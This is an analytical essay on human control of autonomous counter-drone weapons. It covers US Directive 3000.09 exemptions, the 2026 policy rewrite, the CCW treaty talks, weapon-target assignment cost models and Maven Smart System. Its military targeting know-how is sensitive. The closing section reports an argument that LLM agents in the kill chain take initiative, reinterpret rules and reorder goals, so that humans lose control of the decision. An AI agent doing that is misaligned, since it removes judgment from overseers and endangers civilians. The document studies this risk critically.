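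The commander's order at 18:00, "any small drone from the north-east", describes a type rather than a group, so the commander has not selected a target. An interceptor that launches on that order is therefore autonomous. An interceptor with a veto window is also autonomous, but supervised.

With an approval gate, the interceptor is probably semi-autonomous. The directive's definition allows software to find, track, identify and prioritise targets and cue them to an operator, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. Some doubt remains because the directive also defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", which the software at the post has arguably done before the prompt appears. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats disagreement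 over what counts as an autonomous weapon as a critical gap, but thinks updating the definitions would be enough to close it.

Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. In the development review, these officials verify that the design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets. The fielding review requires a demonstration that the interfaces, training and doctrine allow that judgment. This standard is much more demanding because a plausible design document can't meet it. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating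 environment requires a new review.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from all this:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that engage objects in order to defend a staffed installation, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against time-critical attacks or attacks by many weapons at once (saturation attacks)
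- operator-supervised weapons that engage objects in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

A flow chart in the directive turns the exemptions into yes-or-no questions. Suppose US forces ran the post. The fuel depot has staff, and the targets are drones. Taking each effector and setting as a separate system, the chart gives these results:

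| Effector and setting | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile with an approval gate | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Interceptor with an approval gate | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Interceptor with a ten-second veto window | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably not |
| Interceptor with pre-authorisation, operator watching and able to call it off | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably not |
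| Interceptor with pre-authorisation, nobody able to call it off | Autonomous | Yes |
| Jammer with pre-authorisation | Autonomous, non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |

The two "probably not" entries depend on whether one drone 200 seconds away counts as a time-critical attack. The glossary does not define the term, so a programme office that wanted the exemption could easily argue that the drone qualifies.

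Treating each setting separately also overstates how much of the design is exempt. Software often has a switch between manual and automatic modes. An interceptor with such a switch loses the semi-autonomous exemption even if the operator always leaves it on manual, because the exemption covers only weapons without an autonomous mode. If the jammer and the interceptor form a single weapon system, the jammer also loses its exemption, because the combined system applies kinetic force as well.

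The review rules give designers of local air defence systems little reason to prefer an approval gate to a veto window, because both avoid senior review and the window is faster. Exempting these systems from senior review makes sense for a ship facing twenty missiles, when nobody could approve each engagement separately. The exemption may not have been meant for a single unidentified drone over a village, but its wording does not exclude that case.

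An exemption removes only the senior review. The rules on human judgment, interfaces, training and testing still apply, as does the law of war. Pentagon acquisition guidance must require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. That document is a good first thing to request when judging a US system, because it must state which exempt category the weapon falls under. Commanders need approval before modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. If a unit at the post disabled the link for calling back interceptors because it kept dropping out, the modified weapon would need the senior review from which it had been exempt.

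### The waiver and the secrecy of the reviews

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define urgent need. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the weapon should still meet the requirement to allow appropriate human judgment, although three senior officials will not have checked that it does.

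Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the reviewers work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that after the 2023 update, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had been reviewed. Published decisions might have clarified "appropriate" over time, as court judgments do for "reasonable", but without them each programme office has to guess what the word means.

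The department also appears understaffed for related work. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible-AI strategy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). That office does not conduct the senior reviews, so its vacancies are only indirect evidence about how those reviews are staffed.

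### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, and requires a review every year after that. As of early December, no updated directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the one for designers to follow, though the Pentagon may have completed an update without releasing it. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so part of the policy on military AI may stay secret.

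The memorandum gives some indication of what an update might favour. It requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting AI and ensure that their systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" here means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A veto window fits this definition well. A supervisor who reviews the night's engagements the next morning and changes the settings arguably fits it too. An approval gate goes further than the definition requires. The memorandum criticises rival countries for neglecting "appropriate human oversight", but none of its orders requires a human decision before a weapon fires.

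Nguyen and Horowitz, who assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that it places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. (It also penalises companies that restrict government use of their models, a commercial pressure discussed later.) Operators and commanders who must explain their decisions to superiors are accountable in a real sense, but those superiors may have chosen the system, and they have little reason to publish its mistakes.

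Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that possible changes to the directive did not worry him much because he trusts the military to insist on weapons that work reliably. But reliability and human judgment are separate goals. A reliable interceptor will still hit the surveyor's drone if the order covers every small drone from the north-east.

Other recent orders put speed first. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 5 November in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". The memo mainly concerns how the department buys and fields such weapons, rather than how operators use them. The department is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin initial operations by 1 October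 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The updated directive will therefore apply to a department that is trying to field many more of these weapons quickly.

US targeting doctrine guides staffs in choosing and checking targets for planned attacks, and Bloomberg reported on a revision of it in June 2026. The doctrine is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it when circumstances require. Any requirements it sets for staffs who use AI are therefore less binding than a directive, and it gives operators no independent right to refuse.

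### What Congress has proposed

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth before the September deadline to ask what considerations were going into the update. He had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS about a week later. Gallego was concerned that removing people from the decision makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to go to war. This is a version of the escalation argument for human control, and it supports slower decisions at senior level more than push-button approval by an operator at the post. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said that any policy may be outdated within six months.

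According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved the package.

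The provision on planning attacks uses the directive's undefined phrase, so it would not require approval of each engagement either. But because it would apply the phrase to planning, it could cover target-recommendation software that the directive may not cover. It would also turn an internal policy into a statute, which a defence secretary could not rewrite alone.

None of this is law yet. The Senate committee reported its bill on 16 June and the House passed its own on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two. Myers (2026), in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*, describes the draft as an attempt to rein in Hegseth. Negotiators can drop or reword any provision from an earlier version, so a specification should treat the Senate's human-judgment language as a proposal and take its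 wording only from the act as signed. The negotiated bill, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also has a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones. The post's interceptor would be one of these capabilities.

Congress has mostly relied on disclosure so far. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so members should learn of an update even if the public does not. Defence legislation has also required notice to Congress of waivers of the senior review. This notice does not change how much control the operator has, but it makes waivers harder to use routinely.

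### The Geneva talks

International negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have discussed the subject for years in a group of governmental experts.

The expert group considered drafts that used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the American term, "judgment", with the one that treaty supporters prefer, "control". The phrase would not settle the question of approval, because two governments could both use it correctly and still disagree about whether pre-authorising an interceptor for twelve hours is appropriate during an air raid. Even so, some countries found the draft too strong. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States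 block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that the group adopted a heavily watered-down report in September 2026, after both countries had gradually weakened the text.

The CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, had previewed it as a chance to settle the basis of a future instrument. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the wording as it changed:

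| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
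| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A protocol is a treaty text that binds the states that accept it, but an "instrument" could also be a political declaration or a set of guidelines. "Elaborate" leaves open whether the parties have started bargaining over a text, which "negotiate" would have committed them to do. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) likewise reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text. Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules at any later stage.

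### What the main states want

The United States holds that the existing law of armed conflict governs autonomous weapons and that the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and its use. It opposes a new binding treaty and prefers to clarify how existing law applies. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the conference's failure to produce a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

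Russia also regards existing law as sufficient. Løvold reports that in Geneva its head of delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. In the last hours of the talks, Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have committed it to a process but not to any particular rule.

China has expressed support for banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In 2018 it told the expert group that such a weapon operates without human intervention throughout and that nobody can terminate it once it has started. A weapon with a stop button would not fit that definition, so a ban based on it would not apply to almost any design at the post, including the veto window.

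Many European states favour a two-tier approach that would ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and set rules on human control, targets, duration and area for the rest. They differ on how quickly to act. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in pressing for a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

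Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Guardian put the number at more than 100. These states argue that autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges that existing law does not answer. Pakistan told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on the decision on a mandate.

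### Whether the rule should be binding

A state that opposes a binding rule can base a serious argument on the defence of the post. An approval gate is practical with one drone and 200 seconds available, but if forty drones arrive in two minutes, requiring approval of each engagement may mean losing the depot and the people in it. A treaty that required approval everywhere would ban useful defences, while one loose enough to allow them might add nothing to existing duties. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because the difference between a gate and a veto window may be one software setting, which a foreign inspector is unlikely to see and a unit could change within minutes, so a government that obeyed the rule would have to trust that its enemy did too.

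US Directive 3000.09 already contains a rule that varies with context, which weakens the objection about context. The rule distinguishes people from objects as targets, local defence from other uses, and supervised weapons from unsupervised ones. A treaty could do the same, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's "if-then" rules are one attempt. The United States can still fairly argue that a treaty would draw the lines in the wrong places.

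Verification is difficult, but it is just as difficult for voluntary guidelines. A binding rule mostly adds a constraint on a state's own government. A president ordered the directive's rewrite with a 90-day deadline, and a deputy secretary can waive its reviews. A treaty in force would give military lawyers, courts and procurement officers a minimum that neither official could remove so easily. That seems the best argument for a treaty, and it holds even if an adversary can't be trusted. The minimum would have to be specific, though. If the treaty required only "context-appropriate human judgment and control", each state could interpret that phrase for itself.

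Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this when they left the consensus process and wrote treaties without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty made that way could be stricter, because the states most opposed to it would not be negotiating it, but it would bind only the states that joined. An Austrian operator might then have a legal right to an approval gate, while an American operator with the same interceptor would still depend on the directive and the orders in force at the time.

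## How a system recommends a weapon and what its cost model counts

Whichever rules govern approval, the operator responds to a proposal that software has already worked out. To produce the prompt "Interceptor drone against track 1: approve?", the software estimates what the incoming drone is and what it could destroy, and calculates how the available effectors compare. Someone chose what that calculation counts, and different choices can lead the software to recommend the missile, the interceptor or the jammer from the same radar data.

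### From a radar echo to a ranked list

Software classifies the drone by comparing its speed, height, radar echo, radio signals and perhaps a camera picture with patterns from earlier examples. Decision support systems have existed since the 1970s. Early ones relied on intricate decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), while newer ones learn their patterns from large volumes of data. A learned classifier typically gives every possible class a score, and the scores add up to 1. The post's screen shows only the highest-scoring class and its score, "attack drone, 80 per cent".

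That figure is a usable probability only if developers have checked it against outcomes. Of every 100 tracks that score 80 per cent, about 80 should turn out to be attack drones. The score also depends on the mix of drones in the training data. If half of them were attack drones, a score of 80 per cent means that an attack drone is four times as likely as another drone to produce that evidence. But if only one in five drones near the depot tonight is an attack drone, the same evidence justifies a probability of 50 per cent.

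The label also does not show whose drone it is. Suppose the training data do match tonight's traffic, and three in four attack drones in the area belong to the enemy. If nothing else in the air is hostile, the probability that the object is hostile is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The screen shows 80 per cent, but the cost model should use 60 per cent. A reviewer should check which number it uses.

A simple way to rank threats is to multiply the probability that each one is hostile by the damage it would do. If the drone is 60 per cent likely to be hostile and would do $2,000,000 of damage to the depot, its expected damage is $1,200,000. A second drone that is 90 per cent likely to be hostile and would do $1,000,000 of damage to a pumping station ranks lower, because its expected damage is $900,000. Ranking by probability of hostility alone would reverse the order, and ranking by arrival time might too.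 An operator who sees only the ranked list cannot tell which rule produced it.

### The weapon-target assignment problem

The software then has to match effectors to targets. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) traces it back to work that aimed to minimise the expected value of the enemy targets that survive. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) gives the same objective for individual launchers. With limited stocks of several types of effector, the problem is:

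$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{j} x_{ij} \le s_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

- $j$ numbers the targets and $i$ numbers the types of effector.
- $V_j$ is the value of target $j$. For the post, this is the damage the target can be expected to do if nobody stops it.
- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one use of effector $i$ stops target $j$.
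- $x_{ij}$ is the number of effectors of type $i$ that the software assigns to target $j$. It must be a whole number, and zero is allowed.
- $s_i$ is the stock of effector $i$.
- $\sum$ means "add up" and $\prod$ means "multiply together".

The term in brackets is the chance that one shot fails. Raising it to the power $x_{ij}$ gives the chance that every shot of that type fails, and multiplying these chances across the types gives the chance that the target survives every shot.

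Suppose the jammer stops the drone approaching the post with probability 0.6 and an interceptor stops it with probability 0.7. If the operator uses both, the drone gets through with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the expected damage falls from $1,200,000 to $144,000. This multiplication assumes that the failures are independent, which they may not be. If jamming fails because the drone is flying a pre-programmed route without a radio link, a second attempt will also fail, so the drone's chance of getting through two attempts can be higher than the 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 that the multiplication gives.

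With several targets, the best effector for one drone can depend on the others. Suppose the post has one interceptor left and no missiles, and the second drone, which is heading for the pumping station, is immune to jamming. If the first drone were the only target, the interceptor would be the best choice. But jamming the first drone and sending the interceptor after the second leaves expected damage of $750,000, while swapping them leaves $1,260,000. An operator who looked only at the first drone might well think the recommendation to use the weaker effector was a mistake.

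A more serious limitation of the textbook sum is that using another effector never increases it. With one drone in the air, the sum is smallest when the post uses the jammer, all four interceptors and both missiles. If each missile succeeds with probability 0.9, that cuts the expected damage to about $39. It would also use up $840,000 of interceptors and missiles at the prices below, even though the drone might belong to a surveyor. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* even requires every launcher to take exactly one target, which rules out holding fire. A reviewer should check that the system under review can recommend holding fire.

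Practical models therefore add the cost of firing. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) describes two ways to do so. The software can subtract the cost from the benefit and report the option with the best total, or it can treat benefit and cost as separate objectives and report every option that no other option beats on both. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) takes the second approach, but counts the weapons used instead of their price. Keeping the objectives separate leaves more of the decision to a person, who has to judge whether extra protection is worth the extra cost.

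Large versions of the problem are also hard to solve in time. *Distributed Marginal Return* notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A case with 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes, according to *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, while commanders typically need an answer within seconds. In a large raid, the recommended plan may therefore be the best one the software found before time ran out. The post's problem is small enough for software to compare every combination, so any odd recommendation comes from the numbers people entered.

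### One drone, three recommendations

To see how much those numbers matter, take the first drone alone and allow one use of one effector. The value of using it is:

$$p\,[\,qD - (1-q)H\,] - c$$

Here $p$ is the effector's chance of success, $q$ is the probability that the drone is hostile, $D$ is the damage a hostile drone would do, $H$ is the harm from stopping a drone that is not hostile, and $c$ is the price of the effector. Doing nothing has a value of zero.

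For the post, $q$ is 0.6 and the damage is $2,000,000. The harm is $5,000,000 for the missile and the interceptor, which might destroy a friendly unit's drone or drop burning wreckage on the village, and $200,000 for the jammer. The last three columns show the result as the cost model takes in more terms:

| Effector | Success | Price | Damage averted | Minus price | Minus price and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
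| Missile | 0.9 | $400,000 | **$1,080,000** | $680,000 | −$1,120,000 |
| Interceptor | 0.7 | $10,000 | $840,000 | **$830,000** | −$570,000 |
| Jammer | 0.6 | none | $720,000 | $720,000 | **$672,000** |

The missile ranks first when the model counts only damage averted, because it is the most likely to hit. The interceptor ranks first once the model also subtracts the price. When the model counts harm as well, the jammer ranks first, and both kinetic options score worse than doing nothing. Each kinetic hit averts an expected $1,200,000 of damage but causes an expected $2,000,000 of harm, so a more accurate missile would score even lower under these settings.

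The software recommends the interceptor until the harm figure for kinetic effectors passes about $564,000. An official thinking of a lost reconnaissance drone and a damaged roof might have entered $300,000, and the software would have recommended the interceptor. With the harm at $5,000,000, it would recommend the interceptor over the jammer only if the probability that the drone is hostile were above about 95 per cent.

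Scarcity can have the same effect. If the model again leaves out harm but adds a charge for using up one of the post's four interceptors, any charge above $110,000 moves the recommendation from the interceptor to the jammer.

The drone was the same in all of these calculations. The people who chose the cost terms and their values had settled much of the outcome before the operator looked at the screen. A reviewer can measure this influence by asking the supplier to run one recorded track through the software repeatedly, changing one term at a time, and noting the values at which the recommendation changes. The approver needs to know if a small change in a number that nobody can justify is enough to change the recommended effector.

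### What interceptors cost and how many are left

Real price gaps can be much wider than the post's. A PAC-3 MSE, the latest missile for the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, costs $3.9 million, according to CSIS figures reported by Small Wars Journal (2026). Iranian attack drones cost roughly $35,000 each, according to *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US* (2026), a New York Times article carried by the Oman Observer. US protocol is to fire at least two missiles, according to the same article. At those prices, shooting down a drone with two Patriot missiles costs more than 220 times as much as the drone itself.

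Interceptor drones reverse the cost ratio. Army Times (2026) reports that the Merops, which the US Army bought in large numbers during the war with Iran, costs about $15,000 and could fall below $10,000 at scale. TWZ, a defence news site, says the price could be $3,000 to $5,000 for larger orders. Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told Fox News that its Sting interceptor can cost as little as $1,400 to make and is 90 per cent effective. The company has a commercial interest in these figures, but even at ten times the stated cost, the Sting would be far cheaper than a missile.

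An expensive missile can be worth firing at a cheap drone. Peter Mitchell, a US Army air-defence officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, accepts that using a PAC-3 on a $500 drone is unsustainable, but argues that the interceptor should be compared with the loss it prevents. The post's formula supports this, since it doesn't include the price of the enemy's drone. Suppose the drone would destroy a $1.1 billion radar like the one in Qatar that was damaged early in the war. Leaving harm aside, the missile's chance of success, which is 20 percentage points higher, would avert another $132 million of expected damage, far more than a Patriot missile costs.

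The price of the drone matters indirectly, because an enemy with cheap drones can send enough of them to exhaust the defender's stock of missiles. CSIS estimated that the United States had 2,330 PAC-3 MSE missiles before the war and used between 1,060 and 1,430 of them in the first 39 days. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that CSIS analysts put the remaining Patriot stock at 759 to 827 by late July, about a third of the prewar level. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that replacement will take three years or more and concludes that the obstacle is time, not money. A cost model that counts only the purchase price therefore understates the effect of using one of these missiles, because it omits the time needed to replace it.

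A sensible scarcity charge reflects what the interceptor might be needed for later. Suppose the post has one interceptor left, its missiles are reserved for crewed aircraft, and a drone that is certainly hostile and ignores jamming may arrive before the next delivery. Stopping that drone with the interceptor would be worth 0.7 × $2,000,000 − $10,000 = $1,390,000. If the chance of such a drone is above about 8 per cent, the expected loss from having no interceptor exceeds $110,000. Leaving harm out of the calculation, the operator should then jam tonight's drone and save the interceptor. With four interceptors left, the post is much less likely to run out, so the charge should be lower, and a charge fixed for the whole night would be wrong for most of it.

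Defenders already ration in this way. Mitchell writes that when Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024, Israel deliberately let through some it judged less destructive to conserve interceptors. The CSIS analysts warn that smaller stockpiles may force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* also describes interception rates as high but not perfect, even when crews used interceptors extensively. Scarcity can therefore be a legitimate reason to recommend a less reliable effector. But the approver should know that this is the reason, because an operator who thinks the jammer is the best tool for this drone may not prepare for it to fail.

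### Pricing harm to civilians or setting a limit

The $5,000,000 harm figure combines a friendly unit's drone, broken roofs, injuries and possibly deaths, so somebody had to put a dollar value on a death. There are respectable arguments for doing so. The law's proportionality rule already requires comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage. People who decide without numbers make the same trade-off, but a price lets others see it and challenge it. A price also lets the software account for a small risk of harm without ruling out every option that carries one.

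The main objection to pricing harm is that a large enough benefit can outweigh any price. If headquarters decides that losing the depot would cost $12,000,000 instead of $2,000,000, the missile ranks above the jammer, although the harm figure is still $5,000,000. An official who revalued some fuel tanks would have changed the risk to the villagers, perhaps without realising it. Pricing also fits poorly with the duty of distinction, which a larger gain does not override. The formula treats uncertainty about whose drone it is as a cost that a valuable enough depot can outweigh.

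The alternative is a fixed limit, such as "no missile or interceptor below 90 per cent probability of being hostile" or "no kinetic effector while the drone is over the village". Inspectors can test such a rule and operators can remember it. But a percentage limit also implies a dollar value for the harm of wrongly hitting a drone. Leaving aside the price of the effector, a 90 per cent requirement for protecting a $2,000,000 depot makes sense if that harm is about $18,000,000. The limit also permits firing at 91 per cent and forbids it at 89, although no classifier is that precise, and refusing to fire may leave people at the depot to die.

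Limits and cost comparisons work best together. Limits should cover what the law or the post's orders forbid, and the software should remove options that break them before ranking the rest. It can then compare damage, price and scarcity in dollars, but it should show possible harm to people separately, in ordinary terms such as "wreckage likely to fall near houses". The operator then has to weigh that harm before approving, rather than accept a total that already includes it.

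Neither method corrects the post's cost model, which counts harm only if the drone is not hostile, even though the wreckage of an enemy drone can fall on the same houses. The model also has no term for the drone's location, so the interceptor gets the same score over the fields as over the village 60 seconds later.

### Who sets the weights

Different people should be responsible for different inputs to the formula. The chances of success and the probability that the drone is hostile are estimates, which test engineers can check against trials. The value of the depot, the harm figure and the scarcity charge are mostly judgments about what matters and how much. Someone with authority over the post should set them and be ready to defend them, and a legal adviser should review the harm figure and the limits. The supplier can provide a range of values and explain their effects. If it provides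 a default, a busy unit may never change it, in which case an engineer at a company will in effect have set policy on risk to civilians.

The operator should be free to reject a recommendation but not to edit the weights during an engagement, because it is too tempting to lower the harm figure until the software recommends what the operator has already decided to do. The software should not adjust the weights itself either. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that in April 2026 the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons called on states to ensure that these systems cannot significantly modify their own mission parameters. If the post's software lowered its harm figure whenever operators approved several interceptor launches in a row, hasty approvals would make further launches more likely without anyone having decided that they should.

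Changes to the cost model's weights also need to be controlled after a system enters service. Editing one number in a settings file may not seem substantial enough to trigger a new review under Directive 3000.09, but in the post's case it is enough to change the recommendation from a jammer to a missile. A specification should state who may change each weight, within what range, and which changes require new tests.

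### What the approver needs to see

An approver who sees only "Recommended: interceptor" cannot tell whether the interceptor ranked first by a wide margin or because of a doubtful estimate of harm. The screen should also show the other available effectors, with each one's chance of success, price, remaining stock and possible harm. It should state what would change the recommendation, such as "jammer leads if harm is above $564,000". An operator who sees a village on the map can then judge whether harm is likely to exceed that amount.

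The presentation can influence the decision even if every number is correct. Wood, Robbins and colleagues warn that decision support systems are subject to framing effects, in which the same facts lead people to different choices depending on the wording. "Seventy per cent chance of stopping the drone" and "forty per cent chance that this is not an enemy" both describe the interceptor option, and a fair display would include both. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, point out that large language models also write fluent, confident explanations for wrong answers, so an untrained operator may struggle to tell a reliable recommendation from a plausible invention. Figures linked to the underlying camera picture or radar track are easier to check than a well-written paragraph.

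The screen should show what each confidence figure refers to. "Attack drone, 80 per cent; hostile, 60 per cent" is much better than "80 per cent". The screen should also list what the calculation left out. For the post's model, that list would include wreckage from a hostile drone, the drone's position, and the fact that the neighbouring unit has not yet answered the telephone.

The option to wait belongs on the same list as the effectors. Suppose turning the camera takes five seconds and would settle for certain whether the drone is hostile. If it is, which has a probability of 0.6, the missile is worth $1,400,000 and the interceptor $1,390,000. If it is not, the operator does nothing. Looking first is therefore worth 0.6 × $1,400,000 = $840,000, or $168,000 more than jamming immediately. A real camera is less reliable and a delay has its own costs, which rise as the drone nears the village,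 so the true advantage is smaller. But software that compares only effectors cannot recommend looking first, even when that is the best choice. (How the operator should be able to enter such a choice is a matter for the design of the approval step.)

### How Maven Smart System presents a choice

The best-documented current system of this kind is Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to plan strikes and whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September. Maven mostly supports planned and time-sensitive attacks on ground targets, so an error may kill far more people than one at the post,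 but users often have more time.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses public demonstrations and other sources to describe how the system works. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and put a yellow box around each possible target. After the user selects one, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that commanders can also generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the software rank them by strategic importance.

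In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven at a Palantir conference. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a summary and transcript of the talk, lists four criteria that users could adjust when ranking assets: the match between weapon and target, time to target, fuel and munitions. The list does not include harm to civilians. The military may assess that at another stage, and CSIS notes that Maven also brings information about civilian populations into the same interface. But users cannot infer from a "top match" on these four criteria that a strike is proportionate.

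CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour or quality of judgment, but its evidence is much stronger on speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS also reports that analysts can review the software's labels quickly and easily. Neither finding measures how often analysts reject a wrong label, which is needed to judge human control.

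The Pentagon is extending Maven to supplies and budgets. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the war with Iran showed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. If the weapon rankings use those data, a penalty for scarcity calculated at headquarters could change which weapon a distant user sees ranked first. That could be a good way to manage scarce missiles, but the user would need to see the penalty to know why the ranking had changed.

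The customer partly determines how much a person still has to decide after the system makes its recommendation. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that Palantir's platform can connect sensor to effector automatically once an operator has approved the target. In one example, the platform sent the target directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. A Palantir executive said the military can choose how far to automate targeting within legal bounds. Two armed forces could therefore use the same product and both say they have a human in the loop, even if one leaves that person much more to decide.

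### When AI agents prepare the evidence

Maven also includes large language models. According to CSIS, they can answer questions about uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that Maven can sift through libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries. The same article quotes Stanley, who told an AI conference that a human always analyses the situation and applies context and "legal intent". (The suppliers' own terms for such use are a later subject.)

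In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that this assurance fails for agents that use large language models to gather and combine intelligence. Such an agent receives a goal in ordinary language, plans its own steps, uses other programs and sensors, and repeats the process until it determines that the goal has been met. Davidovic does not establish how far militaries have progressed with these agents, but notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for them in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

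Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful and also take judgment away from people:

- **Initiative.** The agent decides whether to point another sensor at the object, carry on with lower confidence or ask a human. Conventional software asks at a threshold that someone fixed in advance.
- **Interpretation.** The agent decides what conflicting reports mean. Even if programmers write a rule for when to consult a human, a language model may interpret that rule.
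- **Goal-directedness.** The agent breaks the commander's order into smaller goals and reorders them as events unfold, which may change what the order amounts to.
- **Memory.** Past observations alter how the agent treats new ones, so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the operator.

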